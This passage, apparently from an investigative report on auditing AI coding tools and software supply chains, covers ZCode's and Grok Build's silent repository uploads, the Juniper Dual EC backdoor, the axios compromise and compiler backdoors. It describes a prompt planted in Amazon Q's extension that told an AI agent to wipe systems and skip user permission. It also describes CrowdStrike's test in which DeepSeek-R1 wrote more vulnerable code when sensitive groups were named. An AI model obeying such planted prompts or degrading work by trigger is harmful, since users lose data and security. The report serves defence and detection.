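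When a vendor can switch a feature on or off remotely, a test's result can depend on its date. xAI's server sent each Grok Build client a setting that turned uploads on or off. By 13 July, a user called wetlink found that the server was sending "off" to the same version, with the same hash, that cereblab had tested. Someone who began testing that day could have recorded no upload and reported in good faith that cereblab was wrong. An examiner should save the settings the server sends as well as the program file.

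### What ZCode packed and where it sent it

ZCode is built around Z.ai's model GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* describes it as an agent that handles files, terminal output, browser context and Git changes. ferstar, a paying user, found the 313 MB archive in a folder called `checkpoints` while freeing disk space.

The archive was unreadable, but ZCode had left a plain list of its contents beside it. The list had 42,411 files totalling about 345 MB, and 86.6% of that was in the `.git` folder. The largest part was a 196.1 MB cache of big binary files, followed by 102.2 MB of Git objects, which hold the project's history. Current source code and documents made up only about 13% of the total.

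A repository's history is often more sensitive than its current files. If a programmer commits a password in March and deletes it in April, it is still in the history in September. According to Stan, the history can also contain abandoned branches, internal hostnames and commit messages that nobody expected an outsider to read.

ferstar unpacked the client to find out where the archive was meant to go. The client asks zcode.z.ai for permission to upload and receives a snapshot number, a size limit, the public key and a temporary pass for Alibaba's cloud storage. It compresses and encrypts the project, then sends the result directly to Alibaba, whose storage service notifies Z.ai that the file has arrived. ferstar also saw that the running program had open connections to Z.ai's address and to two of Alibaba's storage servers. Open connections don't show what passed through them, but they fit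 the code.

DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) summarises ferstar's findings on timing. The snapshot component loaded whenever the client started and needed only a valid login. It took a snapshot before each prompt and again when a task finished, up to 62 times in one session. If the user deleted a pending archive, ZCode made a new one within half an hour. ZCode did not ask users first, and DoNews found that the privacy policy mentioned only the text, files and code that users submit in conversation.

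The 313 MB archive never left ferstar's computer. The summary line of Stan's article suggests that it did, but the body of the article says that the upload failed. 吕 (2026), in *一个313MB加密包，撕开智谱等AI编程工具安全暗门*, attributes the 564 failures to the archive's size, which would make sense given the server's limit.

ferstar then tried a small public repository, and the server accepted a snapshot of 538 files that took up about 15 KB. This is the best public evidence that the whole chain worked. But 15 KB is about 28 bytes per file, less than a typical line of code, so this snapshot can't have contained much of the files' contents unless they were almost empty. It may have been an update that listed the files and included only recent changes. ZCode labelled the large archive "baseline", which suggests that it had other kinds of snapshot too. The accepted upload proves that snapshots reached the server,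 and the failed archive shows what a full one contained. Neither proves that the server received a full one.

Other users' reports make that likely. Stan relays the blogger Feng Ruohang's claim to have seen at least three uploads. Huxiu's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026) describes a business user, under the name Zhang Nan, who says that ZCode packed and uploaded project code and server credentials. The dispute covers nine private repositories. A software company, Taiyuan Chengming, counts six affected workspaces, the largest 410 MB. If the server refused ferstar's archive because of its size, it may well have refused the 410 MB one too. Huxiu notes that the extent of the uploads still needs checking, and a customer considering a lawsuit has a reason to assume the worst.

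### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai replied on the evening of 18 September, the day of ferstar's post. It said the uploads came from ZCode's code indexing feature, which supports going back to an earlier point in a session, undoing changes and generating the project guide, or "Repo Wiki". Generating a wiki page in the cloud could trigger an upload, and the feature had been on by default in the period after launch. According to *智谱ZCode上传用户仓库* (杨, 2026), the company said it destroyed the data once the page was ready and had already fixed the problem.

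Z.ai admits here that uploads happened, and the admission deserves a lot of weight because it was against the company's interest. Its explanation of their purpose is only partly convincing. Letting users undo an agent's edits is a good reason to take a snapshot before every prompt, but the tool can keep that snapshot on the user's disk. To generate a wiki in the cloud, the server must read the code, but it hardly needs a 196 MB cache of binary files. DoNews points out that Z.ai did not explain why the archives included Git history, or exactly what triggered them.

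ferstar argues that a key only the server can use has one purpose, which is to let the server read the code whenever it wants. That goes too far. The same design protects archives from anyone else who breaks into the storage, and a cloud service that writes wikis needs to open them. The key shows that Z.ai was able to read what it received. It doesn't show that anyone read it for another purpose.

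Chengming disputed the claim that the problem was fixed. In a letter described in Huxiu's *智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026), the company said it had still detected uploads in the early hours of 18 September. But Z.ai's statement came that evening, so both companies could be right. An upload recorded on the 19th would have been much stronger evidence that the problem remained.

On 21 September Z.ai apologised again and announced that version 3.14.0 had removed Repo Wiki and disabled the process that made and uploaded snapshots. It also published ZCode's source code. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that ferstar confirmed the upload code was gone but found only two commits, or saved changes, in the published repository. Outsiders can therefore read the repaired program but can't trace how the uploads were added. *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI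 coding's enterprise trust gap* (Li, 2026) adds that Z.ai was preparing an option for its model platform to retain no customer data. That would help future customers, but existing ones still wouldn't learn from it what happened to their code.

### Switches that control something else

ZCode had two settings that a worried user might have turned off, but by ferstar's account neither stopped the upload. The one for improving the user experience controlled only whether Z.ai could train models on the data. The one for indexing snapshots controlled only whether the server indexed what it had already received. ferstar's remedy was to lock the folder so that ZCode could not write archives there.

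Grok Build had a similar problem. cereblab turned off "Improve the model" and ran the test again, and the client still uploaded the whole repository. After the findings became public, xAI added a privacy command. cereblab tested it and found that it changed how long xAI kept the data but not what the client sent.

An earlier, similar dispute concerned Trae, a code editor from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In July 2025 a developer published tests on GitHub in which Trae kept contacting ByteDance's servers after the user had switched telemetry off. That result is weaker evidence of theft than cereblab's, because an editor can contact its maker to check for updates or a valid login. To tell these checks from theft, an examiner has to compare the contents of the requests with telemetry on and off, since the number of connections shows little about what was sent.

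Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. wetlink first reported that Grok Build ignored some privacy settings in its configuration file. But the test computer also had environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the system) that overrode the file. Once these were cleared, the file's settings worked, and wetlink published a correction.

In a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), xAI said of users who had disabled data upload that "this choice was respected". That could be true of the setting in the configuration file and still mislead the many people who had turned off "Improve the model" and thought they had opted out. A vendor's claim that it respects an opt-out is useful only if the vendor specifies which setting it means.

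### What a clean capture is worth

One recorded upload is enough to prove that a tool can send a repository. Showing that it never does so is much harder.

Suppose an examiner runs a tool 300 times and sees no suspicious upload. If the tool made one in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs. If people use the tool a million times a day, a limit of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 uploads daily.

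The calculation applies only to the conditions of the test. Claude Code's hidden marker appeared only with a custom server address, so no number of runs with the default address would have revealed it. Runs can also be less independent than they look. If a server setting turns a feature off for everyone on Tuesday, 300 runs that day amount to one test of that setting.

There are too many combinations of conditions to try every one. Twenty yes/no conditions, such as whether the user is logged in or whether the project has more than 1,000 files, make 1,048,576 (2²⁰) combinations. Testing them all would take about two years at one minute per run.

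Changing the conditions at random helps catch behaviour with simple triggers. If a behaviour needs three particular conditions, one random run in eight will meet them, and 300 runs will almost certainly catch it. If it needs ten, only one run in 1,024 will meet them, and the chance of catching it in 300 runs is about 25%. If it needs all twenty, the chance is about 0.03%.

Sometimes a remote server triggers the upload. Koi's *MaliciousCorgi* describes code editor extensions that sent their operators every file the user opened, and that could also collect files from the whole workspace on command from the server. A capture would reveal the routine copying immediately, but would miss the bulk collection unless the operator sent the command during the test. Koi could describe the bulk collection because the code for carrying it out was in the extensions, so a clean capture is much more reassuring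 when someone has also read the client's code.

### Records that only the vendor has

Once ZCode's archive reached the storage service, neither a capture nor the client's code could show who opened it. Z.ai partly answered this question by bringing in two outside bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the ministry that runs the NVDB, found that the storage area held no data. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, reported that the storage area and its contents no longer existed.

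吕 explains that an empty storage area shows only how things stood after the clean-up, not what had been there, who had access or whether anyone had decrypted it. Z.ai also first said that it destroyed each project as soon as its wiki page was ready, in which case there should have been little left to delete. But NSFOCUS's wording may just be a standard way of describing an empty location, so this apparent discrepancy is only a reason to ask for the deletion records.

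Those records would show when Z.ai deleted each archive, and should cover backups and any copies the wiki service made. Access logs would show which accounts downloaded archives. Because each archive has its own one-time key, a log of every use of the private key would also show roughly how many archives Z.ai opened. If Z.ai received 10,000 archives and used the private key 200 times, it did not open most of them.

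The server's code would show what happens to an archive after it arrives, if someone also checked that this code was running at the time. A dated history of remote settings would show when uploads were on and for which users. It could also settle what Z.ai had fixed by 18 September, if the company had turned uploads off from its server before changing the client.

Chengming has asked for much of this. Its letter demanded operation logs, proof of deletion and an account of where the data went, with a reply by 10 October. It also asked whether data had crossed a border, because some of ZCode's requests pointed to a company in Singapore while the contract was with one in Beijing. A network address in Singapore wouldn't prove that the archives left China, because a server there could have handled only the login.

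In the American case, Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, promised to delete everything Grok Build had uploaded. In an update the same day, 14 July, cereblab noted that nobody had yet confirmed that this deletion was complete either.

A vendor can edit its own logs, so it matters who inspects them. An auditor who is hired by the vendor and answers only the vendor's questions can be honest and still leave out what customers most want to know. It would be better if the affected customers helped choose the auditor and write the questions, and if the auditor published its method as well as its verdict. A court could go further, because it can order a company to hand over records and punish it for destroying them.

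Two checks would make it harder to pass off an incomplete log as complete. Z.ai's server gave every upload a snapshot number, and customers whose computers kept those numbers could give some of them to the auditor without telling Z.ai which ones. An accepted upload missing from Z.ai's log would show that the log was incomplete. The auditor could also compare the log with Alibaba's own records of how much data entered and left the storage area, which Alibaba may keep, at least for billing. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, asked the company for comment on the case and received no answer.

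## Comparing builds to find out who inserted the code

Z.ai and an engineer at Anthropic acknowledged the behaviour that outsiders had found, so nobody had to prove that the companies put it there. But a vendor may say that it knew nothing about the code and that someone else must have added it. Investigators can test that claim by comparing releases, checking signatures and build records, and tracing how the code reached users.

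### What a build diff shows

To make a build diff, the investigator collects official copies of two releases, records their hashes, unpacks them and compares the files. Most of the differences are noise, such as dates written by build tools and changes in minified names. The investigator first removes the dates and replaces the names with placeholders, and someone then has to read the remaining changes.

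If both releases contain the suspect code, the investigator checks earlier ones. The investigator opens the middle release, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeats. With 100 releases, this takes about seven steps to find the last release without the code and the first with it, provided the code was not removed after it was added. Schmalbach's comparison of Claude Code 2.1.90 and 2.1.91 identified such a pair.

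Comparing builds identifies the last release without the code and the first release with it. This shows when the vendor shipped the code, but a programmer could have written it months earlier. Other changes in the same release can also help explain the code. For example, a function that arrives with a settings menu and a help page was probably a planned feature.

Comparing two builds can show exactly what code changed, but not why someone changed it. It usually can't show who changed it either, because a compiled program doesn't normally record who wrote each line. The same code looks identical whether a manager ordered it, an employee added it secretly or a hacker added it with that employee's password.

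### Juniper's altered constant

On 17 December 2015, the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One flaw let an attacker log in as an administrator, and another let an attacker decrypt traffic on VPNs, which many companies use to connect their offices securely.

Juniper released patches without explaining them, so researchers compared the patched firmware with older versions. The technology magazine CIO reported that they soon found that the patches restored one parameter to its value from before version 6.3.0r12. The security consultant Ralf-Philipp Weinmann identified the parameter as Q, a constant in a random number generator called Dual EC.

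A VPN makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The Dual EC generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. At each step it multiplies Q by s to get its output and multiplies P by s to get its next secret number. Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply the output, sQ, by d to get sP, which is the next secret number. They can then calculate everything the generator will produce.

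In an example with ordinary numbers, if Q is 3 and P is 21, then d is 7. With a secret of 5, the output is 15 and the next secret is 105. An eavesdropper who sees 15 and knows d can multiply them to get 105. Anyone could find this d by dividing 21 by 3, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent on this elliptic curve. However, whoever chooses Q can pick d first and calculate Q from it. ScreenOS cut two bytes from each output, so an eavesdropper would have to try 65,536 (2¹⁶) possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

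Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, examined dozens of ScreenOS releases and found that someone had replaced Q, along with the expected answer in the generator's self-test, before the releases of August and September 2012. To find out what this made possible, they bought a Juniper device, installed firmware containing a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted VPN connections they had recorded.

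The experiment showed what someone who knew d could do, but we can't tell from the firmware whether anyone knew d for the Q inserted in 2012. A Q chosen for spying looks like any other, and the generator's output looks the same either way. The evidence that the new Q was a backdoor is circumstantial. Juniper said it had not authorised the change, and an intruder would have little reason to replace one harmless constant with another.

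Older releases show that Juniper itself had added Dual EC in October 2008, with its own Q, and that other changes in the same release exposed the generator's output. A second generator was supposed to process Dual EC's numbers before anyone saw them, but a programming error kept it from running. The random values that a device sends openly at the start of a VPN connection also grew from 20 bytes to 32, and an attacker needs about 26. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. Whoever replaced Q in 2012 therefore used a weakness that Juniper had already been shipping for four years.

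Checkoway and colleagues could not learn from firmware how Juniper had chosen its own Q or why it had picked Dual EC. They suggested that Juniper's version-control system, bug tracker, emails and engineers might provide answers, but Juniper refused to give further details.

Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden that the intruders were believed to be a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", without naming a country. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) named APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence. Bloomberg also reported, citing a former US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon insisted.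 That would explain why Juniper used Dual EC, but not the error that disabled the second generator.

Readers can't inspect Bloomberg's document or question its sources, but they can check Bloomberg's date for the administrator backdoor against the releases. Bloomberg gives 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found the hidden password in a version from April 2013. They warn that their dates come from records that don't agree precisely, but those discrepancies can't easily explain a gap of several months. Bloomberg's sources may have confused two break-ins. The mistake doesn't refute the claim about APT 5, but it is a reason to want to see the document itself.

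### What a valid signature proves

To sign a release, a vendor calculates the file's hash and applies a private key to it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed since. A valid signature therefore rules out tampering by a download site or reseller.

A valid signature normally shows that the file went through the vendor's release process, but not that the vendor intended everything in it. If an intruder changes the source code before the vendor builds and signs the program, the signature is just as valid. Juniper distributed an intruder's value for Q, a constant in its random number generator, in official releases for about three years.

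A thief who has the private key can sign malware without getting into the release process. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, an automated workflow for signing the company's Mac apps, including Codex, downloaded and ran a malicious copy of the software component axios. The workflow had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the attackers probably hadn't stolen it, but replaced it anyway, because a thief could have used it to make malware look like genuine OpenAI software.

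OpenAI also reviewed every program that had gone through Apple's notarisation, a security check for Mac software, under the old certificate, and found nothing unexpected. The same check is useful when a vendor denies making a file that bears its signature. If the file is missing from the vendor's build logs and its hash matches no official release, it is much more plausible that someone stole the signing key.

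### Build records and independent rebuilds

A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file was made. It lists the source repository, the build service and the workflow, which is the script that ran the build. On npm, build services can sign these records through Sigstore, a system that ties a signature to the workflow's identity. The SLSA security framework grades build processes. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from interfering with one another or reaching the signing credentials.

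An attack on 11 May 2026 showed why that isolation matters. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and every file had a valid provenance record.

The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and one of the project's workflows automatically ran their code with the project's own permissions. The code put malicious files into a cache of reusable files, which the release workflow later loaded. During the release, the attackers' code searched the build machine's memory, copied the temporary token that identified the workflow, and used it to publish the packages.

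The provenance records correctly listed TanStack's repository and release workflow, so anyone who relied on them to decide who was responsible would have blamed TanStack. A different record pointed to the intrusion, because both workflow runs had failed but new packages had still appeared. SLSA notes that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a service meeting Level 3 would have prevented the cache poisoning.

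A build is reproducible if anyone can turn the same source code into an identical file. If several people rebuild a release on their own machines and each get a file identical to the vendor's, nobody added anything during the vendor's build. If TanStack's packages were reproducible, a clean rebuild would have produced different files from the malicious ones.

| Successful check | What it rules out | What remains possible |
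|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | Someone altered the file after signing | The vendor, an insider or an intruder added the code before signing, or a thief used the key |
| The provenance record lists the expected repository and workflow | An impostor built the package elsewhere | An intruder interfered with the build, or the source was already malicious |
| Independent rebuilds match the release | Someone added code only during the vendor's build | The source was already malicious, or every build used the same corrupted compiler |
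| Authentic records show that a second person approved the change | One person added the code with no review | The vendor wanted the change, the reviewer missed it, or the two people worked together |

None of these checks can rule out that the vendor wrote the code deliberately. A vendor that wants to hide a function can still sign the software, record its provenance and build it reproducibly. The first three checks are most useful for narrowing down where the code entered.

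Build comparisons also depend on what the vendor publishes. Outsiders can't rebuild a closed tool without its source. The ZCode source that Z.ai published covers only the repaired version, so nobody can use it to rebuild the earlier ones.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Governments can demand more access than ordinary users get. The UK has had unusually good access to the products of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, through the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). The centre is in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directs HCSEC's work, and a separate board reports on it to the government.

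HCSEC had Huawei's source code, but it still had to confirm that the equipment in British networks was running that code. Engineers normally do this by building the source and comparing the result with the installed program. But if Huawei's build process produces a different file each time, a mismatch could come from tampering or just from the build process.

ITPro's *UK gov* quotes a board report that set the goal of "repeatable builds" for every Huawei product in the UK. Huawei had not yet built the necessary changes into its wider development process, and the board could offer only "limited assurance" that the products were safe. Huawei had agreed to British scrutiny in 2010, and more than ten years later the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) was still reporting "progress on binary equivalence", its term for matching source to program. Matching source to shipped software can therefore take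 years even when the vendor cooperates.

The reviewers did find many problems in the code. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary of the reviewers' report from that year, quotes their finding of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* gives an example involving OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Huawei's code contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL from four versions, along with more than 300 incomplete copies and pieces of ten further versions.

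Despite this, the officials overseeing the work did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, Fortune (2019) reports. The NCSC repeated that judgement in a later report, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The judgement makes sense because a spy agency wants a weakness that it alone can use, whereas hundreds of untidy copies of a public library help any competent attacker. It is also more credible because it comes from people whose job was to look for Chinese interference.

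But the judgement covers only the defects that the reviewers found. It can't rule out a deliberate flaw in a product whose installed program they couldn't match to the source. Messy code would also make such a flaw easier to hide, since one more outdated copy of OpenSSL would hardly stand out among hundreds.

### A backdoor missing from the source

Even a careful review of perfect source code may not rule out a backdoor, because the compiler, which translates the source into the file that runs, could add one. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

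Thompson described a compiler that detects when it is compiling the Unix login program and adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second trick: the compiler also detects when it is compiling a new copy of itself and inserts both tricks into that copy. The attacker can then delete both tricks from the source. Every later compiler built with the corrupted one will still contain them, although the source of both the compiler and the login program looks clean.

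In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a method for detecting Thompson's trick, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose an investigator suspects compiler A and has its source code. The investigator first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, B, should do the same job as A, though its bytes will differ because T translates code differently. The investigator then compiles the same source with B, which produces C. If A was built from its own source without tampering, A and C should be byte-for-byte identical. If A contains the trick, they will differ, unless T contains it too.

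The method requires a compiler that gives the same result every time, and the other build tools must match. A successful comparison shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

### Telling a vendor from an intruder

If the suspect code is in an official release, several facts can help show whether the vendor chose to add it or an intruder did. One is who could use the collected data. ZCode's client got its upload permission and encryption key from Z.ai's own server, so an intruder would have gained little from the uploaded archives without also controlling that server. Code that contacts an address unrelated to the vendor is more likely to be an intruder's. An intruder may also skip the vendor's usual tests or publish the release from a different machine. A vendor's own feature usually has a history of discussion, testing and revision.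 The vendor's response to the code is also evidence, especially what it did before anyone complained.

In July 2025, for example, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, its AI coding assistant, with a hidden instruction for an AI agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the incident. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

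Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* compared versions 1.84.0 and 1.83.0 and found a malicious commit among the differences. The build diff alone indicated that Amazon had shipped code meant to destroy its customers' data, but the repository was public, so Zenity Labs could also see which account had made the commit.

On the morning of 13 July, an account called lkmanka58 posted an angry complaint about Amazon Q. That evening it added the destructive prompt to an existing file in the repository, together with a command to run Amazon Q without asking the user for permission. Twenty minutes later it changed the packaging script to fetch that file only in production builds, so ordinary test builds did not contain the prompt. A rebuild with the production setting would have reproduced the malicious extension exactly, so comparing it with the published extension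 would not have exposed the attack.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains how an outsider inserted malicious code. The company's build system held a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed, and the attacker used the token to add code that went into the release automatically. AWS says the code failed to run because of a syntax error. A second AWS bulletin (2025) describes how the attacker got the token. Amazon's system automatically built changes proposed by strangers, and code in such a change could copy the token from the build machine's memory.

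The timing also supports Amazon's account. Its developers began removing the malicious code about 27 hours after the release, and three people reviewed the removal, which Zenity Labs says was unusual for the project. No journalist had yet reported the story, and a company that had planted the code would have had little reason to act so quickly. But Amazon was slow to tell its users. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, about 11 hours after 404 Media's story.

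The hacker's story is harder to verify. They told 404 Media that they proposed a change in late June from "a random account" and received administrator credentials. Zenity Labs searched GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, and found no activity by lkmanka58 in that repository in June. That doesn't disprove the story, because the hacker could have used a different account, and the claimed method is consistent with AWS's explanation. Neither source identifies the person behind the account, and only Amazon's internal records could rule out an employee pretending to be an outsider.

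Some of this evidence was nearly lost. mbgsec (2025), the blog that first published the Zenity Labs analysis, reported that the lkmanka58 account and its repositories had vanished. GH Archive had kept the commits' identifiers, which could still be used to find the commits on GitHub after someone deleted the label attached to them. One of the account's own repositories was lost, but the blogger had looked at it the day before. Anyone investigating similar cases should save the public history before announcing a finding.

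### Who compromised axios

Axios is a JavaScript component that programs use to send web requests, and Microsoft (2026) puts its downloads at more than 70 million a week. An attack on axios reached some users when they installed Claude Code. The attackers began by targeting a person, and Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, quotes the lead maintainer's account of how they got in.

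About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, apparently with fake profiles of the company's staff. During a video meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date and installed the supposed update. This gave the attackers remote control of the computer and access to the maintainer's npm account.

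On 31 March the attackers used that account to publish two versions of axios. A build diff of either would show almost nothing, because the attackers left the axios source code unchanged and added one line to the list of packages that axios needs. That line added plain-crypto-js, which ran a script during installation that downloaded a remote-control program. A reviewer who compared only the axios code would have missed the attack.

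The publishing records were more revealing. Microsoft found that the new versions lacked the usual link to the automated publishing system and had no matching commit in the project's public repository. When users reported the problem, the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete their warnings. Another axios contributor then contacted npm, which removed the versions about three hours after the first one appeared.

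The maintainer was very probably a victim, although a maintainer who had done this deliberately might also blame a hacker. Google's investigators found that someone had changed the email address on the maintainer's account to one the attackers controlled. They also identified the malware as an updated version of a program from earlier attacks.

Google and Microsoft both attributed the attack to North Korean hackers, using different names for what appears to be the same group. In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) named UNC1069, Google's label for a financially motivated group. They called the malware a direct evolution of WAVESHAPER, a program they had previously linked to UNC1069. Both versions contacted their server in the same way, used the same uncommon browser identification and saved later files in the same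 folders. Someone had also connected to the attack's server through a VPN node that UNC1069 had used before.

Microsoft named Sapphire Sleet, which it describes as a North Korean state actor that overlaps with UNC1069. Microsoft linked the account that created plain-crypto-js to the group's infrastructure, and noted that the group often rents servers from the same hosting company.

Using the same hosting company or VPN node is not strong evidence of a link on its own, because many unrelated customers can use the same one. The similarities in the malware are better evidence, particularly if few people had the original code. Google published file hashes and detection rules, which help other researchers find and study the same malware. It did not publish the connection records behind its claim about the VPN node, and Microsoft did not publish the evidence tying the account to Sapphire Sleet.

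The two companies' agreement is reassuring, but they may have relied on some of the same earlier research. Based on the published evidence, the group they named probably carried out the attack, but whether a government ordered it is a separate question.

### Clues that someone may have planted

An attacker who expects an investigation can leave clues that point to someone else. In the Amazon Q case, the malicious change to the packaging script had the same commit message as an earlier change by another user, atonaamz. That user had also created the file in which lkmanka58 later put the destructive prompt. Zenity Labs asked whether atonaamz was an innocent bystander the attacker had used as cover. Copying a commit message takes seconds, so the match is very weak evidence that the two accounts belonged to the same person.

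The lkmanka58 account later posted a complaint in Turkish. This is weak evidence that its owner speaks Turkish, since anyone can use a translation program. The timezone and author name on a Git commit are also weak evidence of who wrote it, since the person making the commit can set both to whatever they like.

Some false clues are meant only to avoid attention, but could still mislead an investigator. The axios malware included "packages.npm.org" in the messages it sent to the attackers' server, gave its file on Macs a name that looked like Apple's, and called its startup entry on Windows "MicrosoftUpdate". Someone who skimmed the logs could accuse npm, Apple or Microsoft. The address the malware contacted was much harder to fake, because the attackers needed the data to reach them.

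Shared techniques can also be weak evidence of a connection. The axios malware hid its text with XOR and base64, and Anthropic used the same two methods to disguise the lists in Claude Code's marker. Both methods are so common that the similarity is no reason to suspect a connection.

The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a planted clue. Its hidden record of the tools used to build it matched the one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky recognized the forgery because the record described an older compiler than the one used to build the program. In 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

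Kaspersky caught the forgery by checking whether the clue fitted the rest of the file. Investigators can check any clue this way and ask how hard it would have been to fake. In the axios case, the maintainer noticed that the fake company and video meeting closely followed a method Google had already described in a public article, which an imitator could have copied. Details that Google had never published would have been much harder to copy, so they deserve more weight, though outsiders can't easily check them.

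Investigators may also use one attribution to support the next. Windows Report's *Microsoft Links Mastra AI npm Supply Chain Attack* describes a later attack on packages from Mastra, which makes software for building AI agents. Microsoft attributed it to Sapphire Sleet partly because the same backdoor and servers had appeared in the group's earlier campaigns. If Microsoft was wrong about who ran those campaigns, it could be wrong about Mastra for the same reason, so the attributions are not independent evidence against North Korea.

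## When the suspect behaviour is in the model itself

Build diffs work because programmers write a program's behaviour into its code. Nobody writes a language model's weights by hand, so they contain no readable rules. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the text it should have produced, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. What it has learned about Tibet or passwords is spread across huge numbers of them, and those same weights also affect its output on other subjects.

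The same prompt can also produce different code each time, because the model picks each word partly at random. Every model writes some insecure code, so one insecure program proves very little. An examiner has to send many prompts with and without the suspected trigger and compare how often the code is flawed. A difference between those two rates is harder to interpret than the readable trigger in Claude Code's client.

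### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported the best-known test of this kind in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company ran DeepSeek's published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or on its servers could not affect the answers.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. They began each prompt with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and usually added who the code was for, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", though this was irrelevant to the task. Some additions named groups or places that are politically sensitive in China, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Others named American companies, a healthcare provider or the Islamic State.

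CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the opening sentence and sent each task five times with each version, for 250 prompts per version and 30,250 in total for each model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the answers with the same guide, and the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%". FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, wrote that DeepSeek's efficacy "declined dramatically" and linked the result to cyber espionage. CrowdStrike had not reported any espionage, and about 73% of the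 answers in its Tibet example had no serious flaws.

The Tibet example also changes both the industry and the place. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an earlier CrowdStrike rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems alone. If the figures are comparable, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points, and the industrial setting accounts for the rest of the increase.

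The model that judged the code is another possible weakness, because CrowdStrike didn't say which model it was or whether it could see the customer's name. Random grading errors would make a real difference look smaller, but a judge that graded code for a Uyghur group more strictly could make a difference appear where there was none.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of these cases its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its reply said only that it could not help. If it refused some kinds of task more often than others, the code it did write for Falun Gong came from a different mix of tasks than the code it is compared with.

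CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to explain the result and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply might have taught it to associate certain names with bad things in general. It compared this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

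### How many answers a comparison needs

Even if the trigger had no effect, the two rates would rarely be identical, so the examiner needs enough answers to tell a real difference from luck. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately

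n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

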